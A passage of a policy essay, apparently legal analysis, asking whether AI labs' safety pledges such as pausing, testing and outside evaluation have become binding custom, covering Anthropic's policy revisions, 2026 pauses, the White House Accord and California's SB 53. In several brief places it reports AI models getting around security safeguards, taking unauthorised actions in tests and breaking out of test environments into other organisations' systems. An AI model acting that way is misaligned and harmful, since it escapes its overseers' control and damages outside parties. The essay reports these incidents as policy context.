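Anthropic kept the old standard as a recommendation. It still thinks that developers of dangerous models should have to make a strong case for safety, and that the best way to achieve this is probably for third parties to decide which arguments are good enough. It asked for similar measures throughout 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in June that two senior figures at the company, Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, had proposed coordination to make a pause possible. Days later, Amodei called for mandatory testing and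 for government power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* lists among the company's aims that AI safety should become "a universal practice backstopped by law". These statements support creating a rule in future, but they are weak evidence that one already exists.

### The versions after 3.0

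Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In version 3.1, of 2 April, it clarified that it remains "free to take measures such as pausing" even when the policy does not require them, and said this had also been true under version 3.0. The clarification was probably meant to reassure people who thought Anthropic had ruled out pausing, but it treats pausing as optional, whereas the 2023 policy included a requirement to pause.

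Version 3.2, of 29 April, strengthened outside scrutiny by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an external review of a Risk Report and requiring Anthropic to get the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. Version 3.3, of 26 May, revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July and was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December.

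Anthropic has also kept up the new publications. It released its first Risk Report with version 3.0, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes a section on how the policy had changed since then. The section's headings cover thresholds, dates, redactions and governance, and none is about restoring the promise to pause.

The Roadmap has also produced some results. One of its goals was to build an internal system that could find ways around Anthropic's safeguards against biological and chemical weapons at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people to report such flaws. Anthropic records in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. The company set the goal and judged whether it had met it, as Williams and Freund had warned, but it also published a target and a date that people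 could hold it to.

### Escape clauses at the other labs

In April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

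If OpenAI ever uses this clause as written, it will have to explain its decision in terms of the framework, much as a state does when it pleads self-defence. That would be stronger evidence of a rule than Anthropic's rewrite was. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from a high standard, which it could lower if competitors fell short, but now starts from a lower standard, which it will raise if competitors do well or if Anthropic has a clear lead.

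Google DeepMind moved in the same direction earlier. In the February 2025 version of its framework, it described some safeguards as recommendations for the industry as a whole and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted them too. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta had also weakened or dropped its pledge to pause by the summer of 2026.

xAI had less to withdraw, because its framework had no conditions for halting development. Its defence of its coding model was not very convincing, and neither was Google's defence of the Deep Think update, but both companies argued as though they had to show that they had followed their own rules. On the Nicaragua reasoning, that gives a duty to test before release some support that the duty to stop lacks.

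Rewrites can also make the rules stricter. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI introduced new safety practices in August 2026 after finding that its Astra model posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. OpenAI described the resulting system that November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now requires a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a model is safe enough, and reviews each model before it moves from research to staff use and again before release. A company that can tighten its rules within weeks can presumably loosen them as quickly, so the change is better evidence of OpenAI's concern in 2026 than of a lasting duty.

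### The labs that stopped in 2026

Labs stopped work on safety grounds several times in 2026, the year Anthropic gave up its general promise to do so. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in explaining the company's new precautions that "we always said we would take action if we felt" that capabilities were outstripping safety and alignment. Altman presents this as keeping a promise, but "if we felt" means that OpenAI decides when the promise applies.

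OpenAI's framework may have contributed to this stop. The 2025 version committed the company to halting development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards, and on 1 September the company announced that Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Of the stops in 2026, this one has the clearest link to a framework's text.

Anthropic said in mid-August that a pause on its most capable models would not be required if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. About two weeks later, Nolan (2026) reported that, after two incidents came to light in late July, the company had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by Britain's AI Security Institute. The pause is consistent with the August statement if Anthropic distinguishes required pauses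 from voluntary ones, as it did in version 3.1 of its policy. Version 3.0 had no threshold for cyber operations, so the policy was not an obvious basis for a pause over hacking.

OpenAI stopped again from 20 September to 1 October, halting training and evaluation of its most capable models. An internal model had got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). OpenAI was responding to an incident, as Anthropic had been in the summer.

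On 28 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. This is the clearest case of a lab giving up a planned product because it failed a standard. But the standard was OpenAI's own, and the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

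On 30 November Amodei announced three restrictions at Anthropic. The company had delayed the initial training of its next model from November until at least January. It had paused the general release of new frontier models because the classifiers that detect and block misuse were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). It had also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

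Anthropic paused general releases because its safeguards had fallen behind its models' capabilities, which is very close to what the old policy would have required. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei described the company's actions as "voluntary and unilateral". He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay in training and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, adds that Anthropic had activated part of its scaling policy earlier in November. The two events may be connected, but that would not make the delay mandatory.

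Amodei also wrote that stopping AI development altogether was "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because he thinks AI can be built safely. He added in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise is broader than any in version 3.0 because it has no condition about competitors. But it has no threshold or test either, and only Anthropic can say whether its beliefs have changed.

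### How much the pauses prove

A pause is better evidence of a sense of duty when it requires a sacrifice, and Amodei argued that six weeks was a substantial one in such a close race. Investors apparently didn't mind, since ABC News reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day, although other news may have contributed. The company also had other reasons to act. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes mounting criticism from AI safety researchers, protests outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of its stock market debut, and a coalition's statement that Anthropic was not a safe lab. Much of this criticism was about how fast Anthropic was moving towards AI that builds its own successors, not about the February rollback.

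The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of the labs, thinks Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. He adds in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that circumstances can force the company's decisions in ways that are not obvious. That makes it hard to infer a sense of duty from any single pause, even an expensive one.

The pauses undermine the claim that no lab could ever stop. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused without waiting for the other to agree. But each company chose when to pause, which models to include and when to resume, and in August they publicly disagreed about whether a pause was necessary. They made separate decisions under similar pressures. By contrast, when the American government directed Anthropic to restrict two of its models earlier in 2026, the company was not exercising its own judgment about whether the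 risk was acceptable.

### What a government's protest would add

Protests by governments would be the most useful evidence, because governments' conduct counts directly towards custom and labs made some of the promises to them. The Seoul promise to stop, which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all accepted, has no exception for careless competitors. A policy that lets a lab go ahead with a seriously risky model because its rivals' models are just as risky is hard to reconcile with that promise. Britain or South Korea, which announced the commitments, could reasonably have objected.

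It is unclear whether any government objected to a rollback, publicly or privately. If none did, their silence would be expected in the absence of a rule, because a government that regards the Seoul commitments as voluntary has no legal right to defend. But silence could also reflect a wish to protect a domestic industry or a preference for private pressure. Anthropic complained in February that governments had come to put competitiveness and growth ahead of safety.

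Silence would therefore not prove that governments had approved the rollbacks. It also could not support a duty to stop, which needs positive evidence that somebody regards stopping as compulsory. If a government protested, it would have to say that the company, or the state responsible for supervising it, had broken a rule of law. An angry complaint that the company had let the government down would not be enough.

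### Publishing and stopping

The rollbacks have weakened the duty to publish much less than the duty to stop. Anthropic weakened its promise to pause but also promised more reports, more often. It published its reasons for the change and, for later versions, marked-up copies showing what it had altered. OpenAI made public acknowledgement a condition of using its escape clause. Both companies treated a public explanation as a requirement for relaxing a safeguard, and neither claimed to be free to stop publishing its framework.

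Publishing a safety framework is not yet a general duty. Mistral and Z.ai had published none by June 2026, and labs that do publish decide for themselves how much to leave out. Publishing also demands less of a company than halting training, so it is a weaker test of whether the company feels bound. Since 2026, statutes have required the largest developers to publish, and Anthropic and others now write separate documents to comply.

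Stopping was a duty and is now an option that labs use when they think it wise. They used it several times in 2026, but the companies with the most detailed promises to stop have weakened them or made them conditional on what their rivals do. Amodei now wants legislation to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. In substance, he is asking Congress to impose on every lab the rule that Anthropic set for itself in 2023 and withdrew in 2026.

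## Do the labs act because they believe the law requires it?

The labs generally say that they don't act out of legal obligation, except in areas that recent statutes cover. They call their safety promises voluntary, and some ask legislators to make them compulsory. A practice becomes customary law only if those who follow it accept it as law, and the clearest evidence of that is usually what they say about their own conduct. The labs came closest to accepting a shared obligation in September 2026, when the leaders of six companies signed an agreement with President Trump.

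### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence dates from 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new official name for AI in general. The signatories were Trump, Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The document has one page of text and one of signatures. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of it and gives its title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

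Each company promises to set up four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and they should stop models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
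4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The first and third layers overlap with two of the six candidate rules, those on testing and outside evaluators. None of the four layers requires a company to publish its results or to stop if it cannot control a risk. So even if the Accord expressed a belief about the law, it would provide little support for most of the candidate rules.

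Trump called the agreement "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", as Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). People who call a promise morally binding usually mean that nobody can enforce it in court. Mascellino reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) that the agreement created no new regulatory requirements.

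Trump's description matters more than a company's would because he speaks for the state where all six companies are based. The International Law Commission says that if a state denies at the time that a legal rule exists, its conduct may not count as acceptance of one. Trump didn't quite deny that such a rule exists, but he called the pact morally binding and told the companies to police themselves, which is hardly a claim that the law already requires these controls.

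The companies likewise say that every company is "responsible for developing its own technology safely" and should earn the trust of its customers and the public. "Responsible" here seems to mean that the job belongs to the companies, rather than that they are answerable in law. They say that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". They promise to carry out the steps "regardless of whether this is required of companies", because they consider them "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone".

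That statement describes what would happen without the controls, and people can consider a precaution vital without believing the law requires it. In the North Sea cases, the International Court of Justice looked for a belief that a rule of law made the conduct obligatory. The signatories left open whether any such rule exists.

Their comments afterwards didn't change this. Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. In Basu's summary, the Accord makes self-regulation Washington's official response to a run of alarming safety failures.

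### A more generous reading

The phrase "regardless of whether this is required" can also support the opposite conclusion. If companies would behave the same way without a statute, they are at least not merely complying with one. "Codify" also often means writing down a rule that already exists.

The full Latin name for acceptance as law is *opinio juris sive necessitatis*, a conviction of law "or of necessity". Some international lawyers think that when a custom is just beginning, states need only believe that a rule is socially necessary, and that belief in its legal force can follow later. A promise to do something because it is critical to everyone's safety fits that description well. On this view, the Accord could be the start of a custom among labs, if labs are treated like states.

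This is probably the best argument for the Accord, but it only partly succeeds. The International Court of Justice used the full phrase "opinio juris sive necessitatis" in its North Sea judgment and still asked whether states felt legally bound. Ruling out a statute as the motive also leaves every other motive possible. The argument would be much more persuasive if, a few years from now, a company had no outside auditor and the signatories condemned it for breaking a rule, not just for being careless.

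### What the signatories have done since

Anthropic has said the most about putting the Accord into practice. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had started to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic explained the decision by mentioning first its own earlier promise and then the Accord's promise of outside evaluation.

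Amodei made that earlier promise in an essay published in September. He proposed that every frontier company should host a permanent team of outside evaluators, and wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing to this step now". Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) followed on 18 September, eleven days before the Accord was signed. Anthropic would probably have admitted METR without the Accord, so the fact that it did so is weak evidence that the Accord made it feel obliged.

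METR still has considerable access to Anthropic. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings and Anthropic cannot veto them, but Anthropic can require redactions in certain categories and decides what falls into them. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, lists customer data, confidential legal advice and details of model architecture among the categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

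METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is an early example of how redaction works in practice. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. METR could freely share its most general conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. For this assessment, it had the right to redact "any non-public information", which is much broader than the categories it had described three weeks earlier. METR may have agreed to different terms this time. Readers learned how much was missing only because METR had kept the right to disclose it.

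Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place examiners inside the largest banks, but a bank cannot remove its examiners. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argued that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it, and that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to people at the labs. Anthropic announced the terms a month later, and the lack of a veto answers some of this criticism, but not the point about revocation. Portugal's claim to cross India had the same weakness.

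In September Anthropic wrote that there were "as yet, no standards" for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. It plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support such evaluators, including their funding and independence. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, has pointed out that evaluators' inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare. Two labs could therefore both keep their promise to hire an evaluator but receive very different levels of scrutiny.

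It is harder to connect any change at the other signatories to the Accord. OpenAI's new system of safety cases and reviews resembles the first two layers, but the company had begun tightening its practices in August. METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, but also with Amazon, which didn't sign. A clearer test will come at the end of December, the deadline a White House task force has reportedly set for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors.

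### Separate documents for law and policy

Companies also reveal what they think the law requires by which document they put a promise in. Just before California's transparency law for frontier developers took effect in January 2026, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet that law and other regulatory requirements. The framework covers dangerous capabilities, protection of model weights and the response to safety incidents. Anthropic said its separate Responsible Scaling Policy would "remain our voluntary safety policy" and set out what the company thinks best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it.

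The current policy, version 3.4, keeps to this division. Anthropic calls it "our voluntary framework" and says it will deal with any legal requirements that go beyond it in separate documents. A footnote explains that "catastrophic risk" has its plain meaning in the policy, and that Anthropic handles statutory definitions, such as California's, elsewhere.

OpenAI similarly separates its Preparedness Framework, which is its own safety policy, from its Frontier Governance Framework, which deals with legal compliance.

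Companies have sorted their promises into those the law requires and those it doesn't. This is stronger evidence against a sense of legal duty than the wording of the Accord, a one-page pact that a few executives may not have weighed word by word. If Anthropic thought an unwritten rule already required its Risk Reports or its plans for delaying a dangerous model, it probably would not have put them in its voluntary policy.

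The label isn't conclusive, though, because a company has good reasons to call a promise voluntary even if it feels bound by it. A voluntary policy is easier to change and probably harder to use against the company in court. Anthropic also enforces the policy internally. Staff can report suspected violations anonymously, the company must investigate them, and the board gets quarterly updates. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed the main procedures.

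People at Anthropic may therefore feel a real obligation to follow the policy without believing that the law requires it. A sports club can enforce its rules strictly without anybody thinking they are law, and it can change them at its next meeting. Anthropic's board can similarly change its policy.

The two documents also overlap. Anthropic says much of its compliance framework grew out of practices it had followed for years, and a single test of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons may now satisfy both documents. Only the promises that go beyond the statutes can therefore help us tell whether Anthropic acts because it believes the law requires it, and Anthropic calls those promises voluntary.

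### What Anthropic told investors

In the leaked prospectus for its share offering, Anthropic warned prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to a Reuters report that Basu cites. A company can give such a warning without accepting any legal duty to prevent the harm. Companies also have a strong legal incentive to list every serious risk, because investors can sue over a misleading prospectus.

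A warning to investors that the law might force Anthropic to hold back a profitable model, whatever its competitors did, would be much better evidence that the company believes it is legally bound. Investors who looked up the scaling policy when the company went public in November would have read in its first sentence that it was voluntary.

### Other reasons to keep a promise

The most obvious alternative explanation is that the labs want to win customers, whom the Accord mentions. At the signing, Huang said that "safety is how trust is earned". An auditor's report helps a lab sell AI to a bank or a hospital whether or not the lab feels bound to commission one. Evaluation itself can also be profitable. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm that helps businesses adopt AI, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in it over five years.

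The companies also had reputations to repair. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. The Accord's promise that models will not hack into systems looks very much like a response to these incidents.

Fear of regulation could motivate labs in two ways. Some may hope that a voluntary pact will make a statute seem unnecessary, and Sacks treated the Accord as more or less settling the matter. Others may expect a statute and want it to resemble what they already do. Williams and Freund count eleven companies that adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's, and these frameworks then became a foundation for regulation, including in California. Compliance will be relatively cheap for a lab whose own practices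 become the legal standard. Anthropic has campaigned for legislation, so it doesn't seem to be trying to avoid a law altogether, but it might still prefer one that fits its own practices.

Recruitment is harder to assess as a motive. Researchers who worry about catastrophic risk may prefer to work for a lab that makes serious promises, and parts of Anthropic's scaling policy seem aimed at employees. Anthropic wants outside reviewers' judgments to carry weight with "the public as well as our employees". It promises to share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 staff, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns. These terms would reassure a worried applicant, but Anthropic might equally have adopted them because it sincerely wants scrutiny.

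None of these motives rules out a sense of duty. Governments protect foreign diplomats partly because they want other governments to protect theirs, yet protecting them is still a legal obligation. But if customers and reputation are enough to explain an audit, we can't infer from the audit what the company thinks the law requires. In the Asylum case, the Court reasoned the same way about safe passage for refugees.

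Of the candidate rules, stopping is the hardest to explain by self-interest, because a lab that stops can lose money and perhaps its lead. But the labs have weakened their promise to stop more than any other.

### Does asking for a law concede that there is none?

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* argued that, as companies' models become more powerful, legislation would prevent them from withdrawing disclosures that "are now voluntary". A sceptic could say this proves that the labs don't believe the law already requires these disclosures, since they would then have no reason to campaign for legislation.

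Passing a law does not by itself show that no binding rule existed before. Governments often write existing customs into treaties to make them clearer and easier to enforce. Ambassadors had legal protection for centuries before states set out the rules in the Vienna Convention of 1961. When Anthropic endorsed the California bill, it said the requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many other companies already followed, which is at least compatible with an unwritten rule.

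A lab can ask for one kind of law without denying that other kinds exist. In its proposals for a federal system, Anthropic asked Congress not to displace claims under state common law, which judges develop case by case. That request would make little sense unless AI companies could already owe some duties to the people they harm.

So a company's reason for requesting a statute matters more than the request. Someone who believes that a rule already binds companies might still want a statute because some companies break the rule or dispute its meaning. Anthropic wanted one because companies could otherwise withdraw their disclosures, and it later praised California's law for ensuring that they can't abandon their commitments "quietly". Anthropic thereby conceded that companies had been free to go back on them. Its argument also concerns publication, the promise with the best record of the six.

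A defender of the labs could reply that a moral sense of duty often comes before a legal one, as it did with the slave trade. In 1820 an American patrol ship seized the *Antelope*, which was carrying about 280 captive Africans. When the case reached the US Supreme Court in 1825, Chief Justice John Marshall accepted that the slave trade was contrary to the law of nature, but held that the law of nations did not forbid it because so many nations had practised it for so long. The prohibition of slavery is now among the firmest rules in international law.

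The reply is historically correct, and "morally binding" may turn out to describe an early stage of a legal rule. But in 1825 moral conviction did not protect all the captives, because the Court let Spanish claimants keep some of them as slaves. The law changed after governments passed statutes, made treaties and sent navies to enforce them. Many other moral convictions have never become law.

### Guidance that companies obey anyway

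So far, most governments have also preferred guidance to law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the European Union and nineteen other jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own. Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Yet only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. Governments' conduct counts directly towards international custom, so their reluctance to impose such duties is a more serious obstacle to the pledges becoming binding custom than anything the labs have said.

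But people can feel obliged by a text with no legal force. In Japan, companies understand a ministry's guidance as an order, although it creates no enforceable duty. They do so partly because they depend on the same officials for other things. In 1965, the trade ministry asked steelmakers to cut production, and Sumitomo Metal refused. The company gave in after the ministry threatened to restrict its imports of coking coal. Japan's Administrative Procedure Act now says that guidance relies on voluntary cooperation, and forbids officials to punish a company for declining.

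Schwab and colleagues cite a prediction that something similar will happen with AI, as voluntary commitments turn into shared standards and into market expectations "that function like regulation".

The American government already seems to be putting some pressure on the labs to do things that are officially voluntary. Its process for reviewing frontier models before release, which rests on an executive order of 2 June 2026, is officially voluntary. But OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request after seeing officials order Anthropic to restrict two of its models. Officials have also reportedly set a December deadline for hiring auditors, which the companies had promised to do voluntarily.

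But the American pattern differs from the Japanese one in important ways. It is only about six months old, whereas Japanese companies have dealt with the same ministries for decades and know what to expect. Trump has also told the labs to police themselves, while a ministry normally tells companies what to do.

Secrecy is another difference. Japanese law generally requires officials to publish their guidelines when they give many companies the same guidance. The White House had not released its review framework when ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, asked the president to do so. The advocacy groups behind the letter objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access. Foreign governments cannot accept or reject a practice whose terms they don't know, so this process can't do much to create an international custom.

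American labs may well feel that they have little choice about giving the government early access to their models, and they may soon feel the same about outside auditors. That would not mean they believe the law requires it. A company that goes along with a request because it fears the officials who made it may stop when those officials lose interest or leave office.

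## What happens when legislatures write the pledges into law?

A pledge that a legislature writes into law becomes binding, but the duty comes from the statute and covers only what the legislators chose to include. US legislators have mostly required publication. California requires the largest labs to publish safety frameworks, and New York will from 1 January 2027, but neither state's law requires a lab to stop if it cannot control a risk.

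California acted first, on its second attempt. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and then convened a working group to suggest another approach, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). The state senate passed the new bill, SB 53, by 37 votes to 0. Newsom signed the final version on 29 September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026.

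### How SB 53 makes a framework binding

Most of the duties in SB 53 apply to "large frontier developers". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted text, defines these as companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (a hundred trillion trillion) and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Developers of equally large models with less revenue have lighter duties.

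Labs rarely publish how much computing they use to train a model, so it is unclear how many models pass the computing threshold. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed only three: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. About fifteen more were within a factor of ten below it. These estimates appear in *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. If the estimates are right, the law does not cover most of the leading models. But it applies to a company as soon as the company starts training a large enough model, and Anthropic published a framework to comply with it even though none of its models were on the list.

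A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a single incident involving a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage. An incident counts only if the model gave expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded human control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful oversight.

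The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of using models inside the company. Legislators chose the subjects but left the content to the companies, so a company could perhaps satisfy the item on outside assessors by explaining that it seldom uses them.

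By the time it releases a new model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can do this in a system card. The company also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use of its models, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. The public does not see these summaries.

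A company can change its framework at any time without anybody's approval. If the change is material, the company must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. That period seems to start when the change is made, so a company may be able to relax a rule, release a model under the relaxed rule and explain the change a few weeks later.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for the largest developers, about whether they are following their frameworks. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. The exemption doesn't cover the duty to follow the framework, so a company that honestly misreads its framework could still face a penalty for violating it.

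Penalties under California's SB 53 depend on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million each. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenues of $500 million, and a far smaller share for the leading labs. Only California's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and rivals, customers and people harmed by a model cannot use SB 53 to enforce a lab's promise. Employees who work on safety can sue if the company retaliates against them for reporting a serious danger or a violation.

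### What the legislators said about existing practice

The legislature declared in SB 53's opening findings that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the creation, use and publication of frameworks as "an industry best practice". This is probably the clearest official statement anywhere that one of the six candidate rules describes what labs generally do.

The legislature's finding is much weaker as evidence that the labs had to follow this practice than as evidence that they did. Legislators called the practice voluntary, complained in the same finding that some developers' reporting was neither consistent nor sufficient, and concluded that reporting had to become mandatory. The law requires developers to publish certain disclosures with each model, though they are "encouraged, but not required" to match or exceed industry best practices in those disclosures.

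Industry practice can still enter the law after 2026. The first of the ten subjects in a framework is how the company incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If nearly all labs began to admit outside evaluators on similar terms, a lab that didn't would have to address the practice in its framework, but it would only have to describe its approach, which could be to refuse outside evaluators.

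California's legislators wanted SB 53 to produce information at least as much as they wanted it to change behaviour. Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify* that AI changes so quickly that lawmakers risk entrenching bad rules if they act early and leaving people exposed if they wait. The state therefore trusts companies to design their own precautions, has them disclose the evidence, and lets public bodies check it. On this account, the law is a first step towards deciding what the substantive duties should be.

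### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. Its final text uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's law and requires similar disclosures. Illinois followed with its own law in 2026. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

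The European Union's AI Act is binding too, and wider in scope. Its heaviest duties apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the EU's AI Office can extend them to smaller models it considers risky. Providers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act is vague about how providers must do this and leaves the details to the voluntary Code of Practice.

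| Candidate rule | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | Yes | Yes | In part; the AI Office receives it, and the public may get a summary |
| Test before release | In part; the company designs its own assessments | In part; a similar approach | Yes, the Act requires evaluation |
| Publish the results | Yes, in summary | In part, through disclosure of safety measures | In part; mostly to the AI Office |
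| Secure model weights | In part; the company describes its practices | In part; the company describes its practices | Yes |
| Admit outside evaluators | No, but it must disclose their role | No, but it must disclose their role | Yes under the Code, with exceptions |
| Stop if the risk cannot be controlled | No | No | In part under the Code; the company sets the limit |

The Code comes closest to the promise to stop. Signatories commit to proceed with a model only if they have judged its systemic risks acceptable, but they decide for themselves what counts as acceptable, much as companies do under the Seoul commitments.

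CSIS compared nine texts: six American state bills, the Code's chapter on safety, the Seoul commitments and a model law proposed by Anthropic. All nine called for a safety framework, published in some form, and for risk assessment and mitigation. CSIS found that the American bills close to existing industry practice had become law, while the strictest had failed. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and placed duties on companies that rent out computing power. None of the later bills that CSIS studied revived the shutdown requirement.

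The same thing happened within a single bill in New York. An early version would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed too high a risk, and would have required outside evaluations. Both provisions were gone by the time Hochul signed it. In California, legislators added mandatory outside evaluations to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed them before the final vote.

Illinois is an exception, because its law requires outside evaluation and places duties on the evaluators too. So legislators can go further than the industry's general practice, at least on this point. OpenAI has backed the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

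This pattern could arise if legislators were writing down an accepted practice, but also if companies could block anything they disliked. CSIS doesn't think the states simply copied Europe. The same few companies, academics and campaigners took part in nearly all the negotiations, and the texts influenced one another. Yoshua Bengio, for instance, campaigned for SB 1047 and then chaired one of the groups that wrote the EU Code. Because the texts share so many contributors, their agreement is weaker evidence of a general conviction than agreement among independent texts would be.

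In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it signed the EU Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law contains a much narrower version, which lets the state accept compliance with an equally strict federal standard instead of its own, but only for incident reporting.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated "High" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated that framework, and therefore the law.

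The dispute was about when certain safeguards apply. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the framework requires special protections for models with high cyber risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the high-risk threshold and that OpenAI appeared to have released it without these protections.

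OpenAI replied that the protections were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It had written this in the safety report published with the model. It believed the model lacked this ability, so the protections did not apply. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said the safety report had clarified it.

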